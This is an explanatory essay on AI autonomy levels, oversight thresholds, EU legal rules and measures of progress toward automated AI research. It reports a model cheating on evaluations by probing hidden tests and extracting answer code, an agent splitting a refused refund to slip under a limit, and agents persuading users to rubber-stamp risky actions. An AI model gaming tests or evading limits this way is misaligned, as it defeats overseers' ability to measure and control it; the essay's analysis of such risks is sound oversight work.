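*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. The paper names each of its five levels after the user's role and illustrates them all with one agent and one request, a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022. The model, tools and computer stay the same at every level.

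| User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (level 1) | Suggests searches, summarises documents and completes code when asked | Plans and directs all the work; the agent does nothing without a request or approval |
| Collaborator (level 2) | Drafts a plan and does its share of the tasks in parallel with the user | Edits the plan and the results directly, divides up the tasks, and can take over any of them |
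| Consultant (level 3) | Plans and does the work, asking for advice and preferences along the way | Comments, requests changes and pauses the agent, but may be unable to edit its work or take over |
| Approver (level 4) | Chooses the sources, data and methods itself | Supplies passwords, resolves failures, and signs off on consequential actions, including types listed in advance |
| Observer (level 5) | Does everything and works around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

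In this example, the agent takes over most of the decisions between levels 3 and 4. The level 3 agent shows the user its plan and revises it in response to comments, while the level 4 agent shows its plan only for transparency. Before writing the report, a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants in it. The level 4 agent picks a format and asks for confirmation, so the user can only accept or reject a choice the agent has already made.

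Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only use a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. If autonomy is a design choice, a developer can limit it without building a weaker model. The developer can sell a strong model with a low level of autonomy, and an outsider can hold the developer to that level.

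They propose *autonomy certificates* for this. A developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a structured argument that the agent will operate at a given level and no higher. The third party would test the claim and issue a certificate stating the maximum level. Any change to the agent's model, tools or operating environment would require renewal.

The proposed test partly undoes the separation between autonomy and capability. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, then gradually adds user involvement until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least involvement that suffices determines the level. An agent that never asks for anything and can't be interrupted except by shutting it down is a level 5 agent by design, but if it is bad at its job, it would fail the first round and could not be rated at level 5. A certifier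 would need to examine separately what the agent asks for and what users can stop.

The levels also don't measure authority. A level 5 agent that writes an economics report decides nothing, because its reader can ignore the report. The certificate covers the agent, its tools and its environment, but not the user's attention, so a level 4 certificate, like the AI Act's categories, would not show that a user had drifted into approving everything. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem at level 4, and add that a misaligned agent might gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. They also point out that an agent that can do something dangerous after one easy approval is about as risky as one that needs no approval.

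### Four trust thresholds

Engin and Hand name four thresholds at which the relationship between people and a system changes enough to need different oversight. In their view, crossing a threshold isn't necessarily bad, but crossing it without changing the oversight creates significant risk. They define each threshold briefly and largely leave operators to work out how to recognise when one has been crossed.

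The *verification-to-delegation* threshold is the point at which people can no longer check every output. An operator can detect it by comparing the amount of work with the time available to review it. Suppose an insurer has four reviewers who each work seven hours a day, and a proper check of a letter drafted by AI takes seven minutes. The team can check 240 letters a day. If the system drafts 900 a day and reviewers still approve every one, they spend less than two minutes on each letter on average, and the insurer has delegated the work to the system even if its procedures require a proper check.

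Engin and Hand recommend moving to statistical auditing and better handling of exceptions. Both are needed because a random sample that reliably catches common errors can still miss rare ones. If 1 percent of letters contain a serious error, a random sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). If the rate is one in a thousand, the chance falls to about 26 percent. Errors that are both rare and very damaging require a rule that sends a person every relevant case, such as every letter that refuses a claim for surgery.

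At the *process-to-outcome* threshold, understanding how a system works is no longer enough to justify trusting it. One sign is that experts who have read the system's explanations still can't predict what it will do with a new case. More documentation is unlikely to help at that point. Engin and Hand say oversight should shift to validating outcomes, which for a lender would mean checking whether approved borrowers repaid their loans.

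Validating a system by its outcomes is a weaker substitute for understanding it when mistakes are slow to appear or too dangerous to test. Loans take years to fail, so a lender may be validating a model it has already replaced. The lender also doesn't learn which of the applicants it rejected would have repaid. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of applicants the system would reject, but it would lose money on the bad loans among them. A hospital could not ethically run the same test with a treatment it believed to be harmful.

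This section is mainly about the *information-to-authority* threshold, where the system stops merely recommending and starts to decide. Sometimes an operator crosses it openly, by connecting the system's output to a payment system or changing an approval step into a veto period. As on the ten-level scale, the sign is then that the action goes ahead if nobody responds. At other times the system gains de facto authority while the procedure stays the same, and the operator has to look at behaviour such as the override rate to detect the change. Engin and Hand say this happened in credit scoring, where reviewers increasingly deferred to algorithms classified as "decision-support tools".

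A system needs stronger ways to override it and formal rules on accountability before it crosses this threshold. An override added afterwards may not work in practice, because a team that has relied on the system for two years may no longer have the staff or skills to overrule it. The accountability rules should also specify in advance who answers for a bad decision.

The *individual-to-collective* threshold applies when several systems interact and produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. For example, a purchasing agent might buy more stock when the price rises, to avoid paying still more later. This is prudent for one agent, but ten agents doing it can drive up the price by reacting to each other's orders. An operator can look for the threshold by running the agents together in a simulation and checking whether the result matches what separate tests predicted. If it doesn't, certifying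 each agent separately is not enough. Engin and Hand say that oversight must then validate the behaviour of the whole network, but they don't describe how.

A threshold needs a quantity, a value, a judge and a duty. Engin and Hand mainly supply the duty, so an operator who adopts their scheme has to choose the other three, with a rule such as "if reviewers have less than five minutes per letter for two weeks running, the head of claims starts a sampling audit". Their four thresholds are best seen as a list of places where operators need such rules.

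### Limits attached to actions

An operator can also limit what the system may do in a single step, without classifying the system as a whole. The shop might let its agent pay refunds of up to $500 and require a clerk's approval above that. This threshold is complete because it has a quantity (the refund amount), a value ($500), a means of detecting a crossing (the payment software) and a duty (to ask a clerk). Feng and colleagues warn that level 4 agents may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A limit in the payment software deals with this difficulty because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement.

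A limit on single actions fails when small actions add up. Suppose a customer asks for five refunds of $480 in one afternoon, or the agent splits one large refund into five parts because the full amount was refused. Each refund is under $500, so the software pays all five, a total of $2,400, without a person seeing any of them. The table shows what changes if the shop adds a limit of $1,000 per customer per day.

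| Refund | Amount | Total if paid | $500 limit only | With the $1,000 daily limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $480 | $480 | Paid | Paid |
| 2 | $480 | $960 | Paid | Paid |
| 3 | $480 | $1,440 | Paid | Held for a clerk |
| 4 | $480 | $1,920 | Paid | Held for a clerk |
| 5 | $480 | $2,400 | Paid | Held for a clerk |

The shop's loss without a clerk's approval falls from $2,400 to $960. But if the total resets at midnight, the agent can pay $960 at 11 p.m. and another $960 an hour later, so a rolling 24-hour window is safer. The shop also needs a limit on the agent's total across all customers, because an agent that wrongly refunds $480 to each of 200 people pays out $96,000 without taking any customer over $1,000.

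If several agents pay refunds, they must share one count of the money left and reserve each refund before paying it. Otherwise two agents could both see that $500 remains and both spend it.

Rules based on monetary value work poorly for actions that have no price. Deleting a customer's records may cost the shop nothing that day, but without a backup, nobody can restore them. Operators therefore need a separate rule based on whether an action can be reversed. They can often make an action reversible by changing how the agent carries it out, such as having it archive records for 30 days before deleting them or hold an email for ten minutes before sending it. These delays help only if someone reviews the action before the delay ends. If an action can't be undone or delayed, such as publishing confidential data, the only option is to require approval beforehand.

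The limit on value stops a single large mistake, the cumulative limit stops many small ones, and the rule on reversibility preserves the chance to correct any that get through. None of the three guarantees that a clerk will read a request carefully. Lowering the refund limit from $500 to $20 would send far more requests to the same clerks, so a change meant as a precaution could push the shop past the verification-to-delegation threshold. A limit should be low enough to catch the costly cases but not so low that people lack time to examine them.

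### The legal lines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A decision about a small refund probably wouldn't qualify.

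There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

Under 2018 guidelines from European data-protection authorities, a decision still counts as "solely" automated if an employee just clicks "approve" on every result. They require human involvement to be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

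The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely a person is to repay and sends the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the banks made the decisions.

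The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused consumers with low scores a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and the bank generally couldn't provide one.

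*SCHUFA* is the closest thing in EU law to a rule about de facto authority, because the score's legal status depends on how much the bank relies on it. It is difficult to apply as a threshold, since the Court gave no figure for "strongly". A bank that refuses 98 percent of applicants with low scores fairly clearly relies strongly on the score, but it is unclear whether one that refuses 60 percent does, particularly since some of those applicants would have been refused for other reasons. The agency's duty also depends on how banks use the score, which it may not be able to observe, so a cautious agency would ask them how often they depart from it.

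The AI Act starts from the system's intended purpose. The exemption for listed systems that don't materially influence decisions, in Article 6(3), applies only if the system meets at least one of four conditions. The system is intended:

- to perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- to improve the result of work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a finished letter;
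- to detect patterns in past decisions or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, as when a school checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern;
- to do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating the documents in a file.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. A credit score is a profile, so a system like SCHUFA's is high-risk even if banks rarely follow it. This is stricter than Article 22 in one way, because nobody has to measure how much banks rely on the score, but it covers only the uses the Act lists. The entry on creditworthiness excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so a bank could let one block customers' payments by itself and that entry wouldn't cover it. Article 22 might still apply if a blocked payment affected the customer seriously enough.

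The provider makes the Article 6(3) assessment and must document it before putting the system on the market. The *SCHUFA* test depends on actual use, so it can account for a change in practice years after the sale.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to stop the system safely and be aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

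Most of these provisions ensure that people can intervene, but they don't set a minimum review time per case or a rate of disagreement that should prompt an inquiry. A bank could train its staff, give them an override button and satisfy much of Article 14 even if the staff accept every recommendation. The requirement for two confirmations is firmer because it specifies what people must do before the result has any effect, but both people can still accept the system's output without questioning it.

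### Feedback loops and the "accountability horizon"

These rules assume that someone can be held responsible when a decision goes wrong. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that this becomes impossible for some combinations of people and AI agents. They say the problem requires both high autonomy and a feedback loop containing at least one person and one agent, such as a doctor who corrects a diagnostic model that then adapts to the corrections. Without such a loop, they say, a system remains governable at any level of autonomy.

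The argument divides responsibility for an outcome into shares, and requires an acceptable division to satisfy four conditions:

- Only those who causally affected the outcome have a share.
- Nobody's share is larger than the probability they could have assigned to the outcome, given what they did and what they knew.
- At least one share is larger than some minimum.
- The shares add up to 1.

For the theorem, Tibebu and Shemtaga measure an agent's autonomy by multiplying the degree to which it acts without human approval by the degree to which it forms beliefs independently of its supervisor. A treatment model with values of 0.25 and 0.70 scores 0.175. Let Λ be the lowest score among the agents in the loop. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee its outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because everyone's prediction depends on an agent that is partly unpredictable.

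If the loop has N members, their shares can therefore add up to at most N(1 − Λ). The shares have to total 1, so no acceptable division exists when N(1 − Λ) is less than 1, or equivalently when

Λ > 1 − 1/N.

The right-hand side is the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three, it is about 0.667. If Λ is 0.70, each member can have a share of at most 0.30, so the three shares total at most 0.90 and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga's hypothetical hospital, with a Λ of 0.175, is well below the horizon, and their hypothetical trading firm, at 0.621, is just below it.

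The arithmetic is correct, but the condition about foreseeability produces the impossibility even without AI. Suppose a driver looks at a phone, runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of hitting someone, and hits a pedestrian. The condition caps the driver's share of responsibility at 0.001, so nearly all of the responsibility is left unassigned unless other people could foresee the accident much better. Courts instead ask whether the risk was foreseeable enough that the driver should have avoided it, and a driver who should have avoided it can be fully responsible. The example has no loop and no autonomous agent, so it also contradicts the claim that systems without loops always remain governable.

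The argument that autonomy limits foresight also has a gap. Some outcomes are easy to predict without knowing anything about the agents. If a loop approves 95 percent of applications, anyone can expect an approval with 95 percent confidence, however autonomous the agents are. But when Λ is 0.70, the bound of 1 − Λ would limit that confidence to 30 percent. An appendix to the paper includes the outcome's underlying frequency in a related bound, but the main lemma leaves it out. Once the lemma includes it, an outcome's frequency can matter more than the agents' autonomy, and the horizon no longer marks the boundary.

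The result in the other direction, that an acceptable division always exists below the horizon, is no stronger. It requires the members' probabilities to add up to at least 1, which Tibebu and Shemtaga take from a legal principle about causation rather than deriving it from the model. Their lemma sets only a maximum for each probability, so it can't guarantee a minimum for the sum.

Several further assumptions limit what the theorem could say about real organisations, even if those steps were repaired:

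- AI agents may have shares of responsibility. In the hospital example, the doctor in the loop can have at most 0.825, so at least 0.175 goes to software. Tibebu and Shemtaga count this as a legitimate result, although a patient can't sue a treatment model.
- Nobody outside the loop affects the outcome. The appendix argues that an outsider's action doesn't change the rules by which the loop's members behave. But an outsider can change the inputs to those rules, as a manager does by cutting staff. The proof thereby excludes the managers and developers whom a court would probably look at first.
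- The loop settles into a single stable state. Runaway loops, which are arguably the most dangerous kind, fall outside the theorem.
- Anyone who can foresee an outcome to any degree has also helped cause it, and the reverse. A weather forecaster is a counterexample.
- Each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its human supervisor would do and what it would do independently. Tibebu and Shemtaga offer a looser alternative to this assumption, but it leads to the same faulty step about foresight.

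The formula also implies that adding participants to a loop makes responsibility easier to assign, because every new member can take another share. The horizon rises from 0.5 for a loop of two to 0.9 for a loop of ten. The implication seems doubtful, since it is hard in practice to find out which of ten departments caused a mistake.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions, but the test could not have found any because they calculated the unassigned responsibility as 1 − N(1 − Λ), which is by algebra positive exactly when Λ is above the horizon. They acknowledge that the experiments show only internal consistency and that nobody has yet estimated these quantities for deployed systems.

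The theorem therefore doesn't establish that feedback loops determine whether responsibility can be assigned. It is still plausible that when a model learns from a doctor's corrections while the doctor is learning to trust the model, an investigator could struggle to work out whose error came first. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from observing and adapting to their reviewers' responses within the same round of decisions. A hospital could do this by freezing the model between scheduled updates and keeping a record of each version. It could also name in advance the person responsible for the loop's results, and the proof doesn't show that this would fail.

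## Measuring how close a model is to a threshold

No single test can show whether a model could run an AI company's research, so evaluators measure something easier and use the results to estimate how close the model is to the threshold. Much of the public evidence comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests models for several large developers without accepting payment. The developers supply most of the rest, from records of how their own staff use AI.

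### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It indicates the difficulty of the task rather than how long the model works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then connects the AI model to a program that lets it use tools, adjusts this set-up on a few practice tasks, and runs the agent six times on each task in a separate test set. Finally, it fits a curve to the results that predicts how likely the model is to succeed at a task of a given length. The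 curve is logistic, and with task length on a logarithmic scale it can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

The table gives the series up to spring 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The first four values come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the next three come from METR's data file as copied in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. For the last model, the 50% figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and the 80% figure from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

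| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes |
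| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours | About 4 hours |

The two values for Opus 4.6 imply a *k* of about 0.59. The curve then predicts that the model completes about 74 percent of two-hour tasks and 30 percent of 48-hour tasks.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than a model's time horizon to estimate that horizon, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has publicly warned that such estimates are very noisy. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

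The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, though the models themselves had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Critics have objected to the 50% standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, writes that the main problem with generative AI is reliability, which a graph requiring only 50% success doesn't address. The table partly supports him, since the 50% horizon doubled between GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 while the 80% horizon rose by only four minutes. METR replies that the two horizons have shown very similar trends over the years, and that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. Extrapolating the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 99% horizon of about 19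 seconds, but that figure may reflect the shape of the curve more than the model's performance.

Reliability matters more when work is harder to check. If a computer can verify the answer, a developer can run several copies of a model and keep the attempt that works. Four attempts with a 50 percent success rate would have a 94 percent chance of at least one success if they were independent, but attempts at the same task aren't. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which are close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition would help only with the last group. For work that nobody can check easily, such as choosing a research direction, the 80 percent horizon is a better guide, though even that may overstate what the model can do.

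In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to the tasks and to the small, unrepresentative group of people whose completion times serve as the human baseline. The tasks can be scored by software, involve no other agents, and rarely penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges these differences from real work. It also says its human times reflect the speed of a new hire or freelancer better than that of an employee who knows the project, so a "two-hour" task might take that employee much less time.

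### Scoring a model that cheats

METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a horizon can depend on the scoring. METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

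| How METR counts the cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, the difference equals about a year and a half of progress.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Cheating should count as a failure when the model can't solve the task, but a model that cheats because cheating is quicker might have solved it honestly. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. For a threshold on hacking, getting into the hidden files is also evidence of hacking ability.

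METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These are reasonable grounds, but the trend is least useful for detecting a model that departs from it.

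OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions because of that review, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. It added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 in seven months means doubling about every four months.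 The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the agreement is only approximate.

The models did much worse when the work required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

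A week-long horizon on programming tasks is only partial evidence about automated research. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by having software check the answers, but the choice of a research question is harder to check this way because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### The share of research that AI does

A developer can also track how much of its own work AI does. Anthropic publishes an R&D Automation Index for this purpose. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The figure covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, a level Anthropic labels AL4.

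This share is closer to what the thresholds for automated research describe than any benchmark is, but it depends heavily on who rates the work and how. Anthropic used its own models as the raters. The share can also rise because the mix of work changes. If a company starts 1,000 small experiments that it would never have run without AI, the AI-led share of its experiments goes up, even if people do as much of the important research as before.

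OpenAI measures how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November post in the same series, *Research acceleration*, gave estimated success rates by length of task:

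| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So the "intern" can complete some tasks that last for days, but in October it still failed or needed help on about two in three tasks that would take most of a working day. Agents' success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them, and 25 percent for writing code to run models for users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* also reports 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis, and 43 percent for building research infrastructure.

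Some of the improvement may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate, as OpenAI acknowledges in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Researchers may have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would raise the success rate without any improvement in the model. But they may also have started to delegate harder tasks, which would hide an improvement.

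In the same article, Infobae reports an OpenAI survey in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. The survey question closely matches the wording of OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which compares a model's effect with that of a mid-career research engineer assistant. Companies rarely turn their thresholds into questions that people can answer. The survey was small, though, and it measured only preference. A researcher might prefer an agent because it is available at any hour, even if an engineer would contribute more to the research.

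OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, they said they had developed some of the ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. One said they had come up with the main idea themselves, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Such interviews don't produce a number that could serve as a threshold, but they provide evidence about where research ideas come from, which success rates don't measure.

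Naam uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do. On real research tasks, he calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Experts who know a project can work up to ten times as fast as the people METR hires, which may explain part of the gap. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates would be three or four times as long.

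Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to read METR's hours as hours of company work, but it is weaker evidence that automated research is far away. OpenAI's agents already complete nearly half of tasks lasting two to four hours, so the comparison looks different at 50 percent success. If the company's horizon grows as fast as the benchmark's, a 33-fold gap amounts to about five doublings. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

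### How fast the models are improving

Several thresholds for AI research refer to the pace of progress, which METR measured at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Anthropic let METR see internal data on benchmarks, algorithms and computation, including results for unreleased models, and interview about 15 staff. METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number.

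According to extracts quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Given other uncertainties, METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

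An estimate of 1.9 is very close to the doubled pace in Anthropic's 2025 upper threshold, and the interval includes values above and below it. The comparison isn't exact, because that threshold used an earlier reference period and measured "effective scaling", whereas METR compared benchmark scores with those from March 2024 to October 2025. METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. The index may also overstate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to verify.

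The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute, but a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. METR had access to non-public data on these, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check how METR reached its figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

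The public still learned something from the review that it couldn't have learned from Anthropic alone. METR compared its data with Anthropic's public risk report from August and concluded that the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Asking employees how much faster they work gives a much higher number. Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if everyone answered accurately, a company wouldn't speed up by the same factor. Suppose a researcher spends half their time writing code, and AI makes them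 12 times as fast at it. The whole job then goes about 1.8 times as fast, because the other half takes as long as before.

People can also misjudge their own speed. METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 percent, but they had actually taken 19 percent longer with it (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the abstract). The tools are now far better, so the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026, but the developers' misjudgement is still a reason for caution about polls. When Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold productivity gain from an earlier model, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times.

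### Log-perplexity

All these measures have to change as models improve, because tasks that are hard for one generation are easy for the next. In a November 2026 article for OpenAI, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, which doesn't depend on any particular task. He also argued that developers should agree on limits based partly on that measure.

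A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. *Log-perplexity* is the model's average error on text that it did not see in training:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln(pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th token before seeing it. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score zero. Raising *e* to the power of L gives the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

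OpenAI's published values are for its internal codebase, so they measure how well each model predicts code. The table assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure. The last column is the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Probability of correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
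| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent OpenAI model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

These small differences compound over a passage. A model at 0.76 assigns a typical 100-token stretch of code about three million times (e^15) the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems when the company moved to a model at about 0.76. He also says nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. This limits the measure's use as a capability threshold, because a developer who sees that a model is at 0.70 can't tell from that number whether the model can build a weapon or run a research team.

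He acknowledges four limits. Companies use different datasets, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about. It doesn't reflect advances made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason step by step. And nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable.

The third limit is serious because someone who watched only perplexity would have missed most of the change in OpenAI's models between early 2023 and the end of 2025. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as the blogger thezvi points out. Over the same period, METR's time horizon for OpenAI's models rose from 4 minutes to 5.9 hours, a nearly 90-fold increase.

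The remaining distance is hard to interpret because the floor is unknown. If the lowest possible score is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error. If the floor is 0.30, the same improvement removes only about 17 percent.

Comparisons between companies also depend on how each model divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but a model needs fewer of them. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 per token with tokens that average four bytes of text, and another has a loss of 0.90 with tokens that average five. Converted to bits per byte (L divided by the number of bytes per token and by ln 2), their losses are 0.29 and 0.26, so the second model predicts text better despite its higher loss per token.

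Microsoft has shown that a direct comparison is possible. It reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model using OpenAI's tokens and, with permission, OpenAI's evaluation data. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive, suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte and would need a different shared dataset. Each company would also have to keep that dataset out of its training data, or its model could score well by memorising it.

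The measure is more useful for a single company. OpenAI's scores improved sharply in 2026. Pachocki attributes this mostly to long-term investment in research and computation, and only in small part to automation. The mathematician and philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI had little held-out data.

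### Direct tests of autonomy

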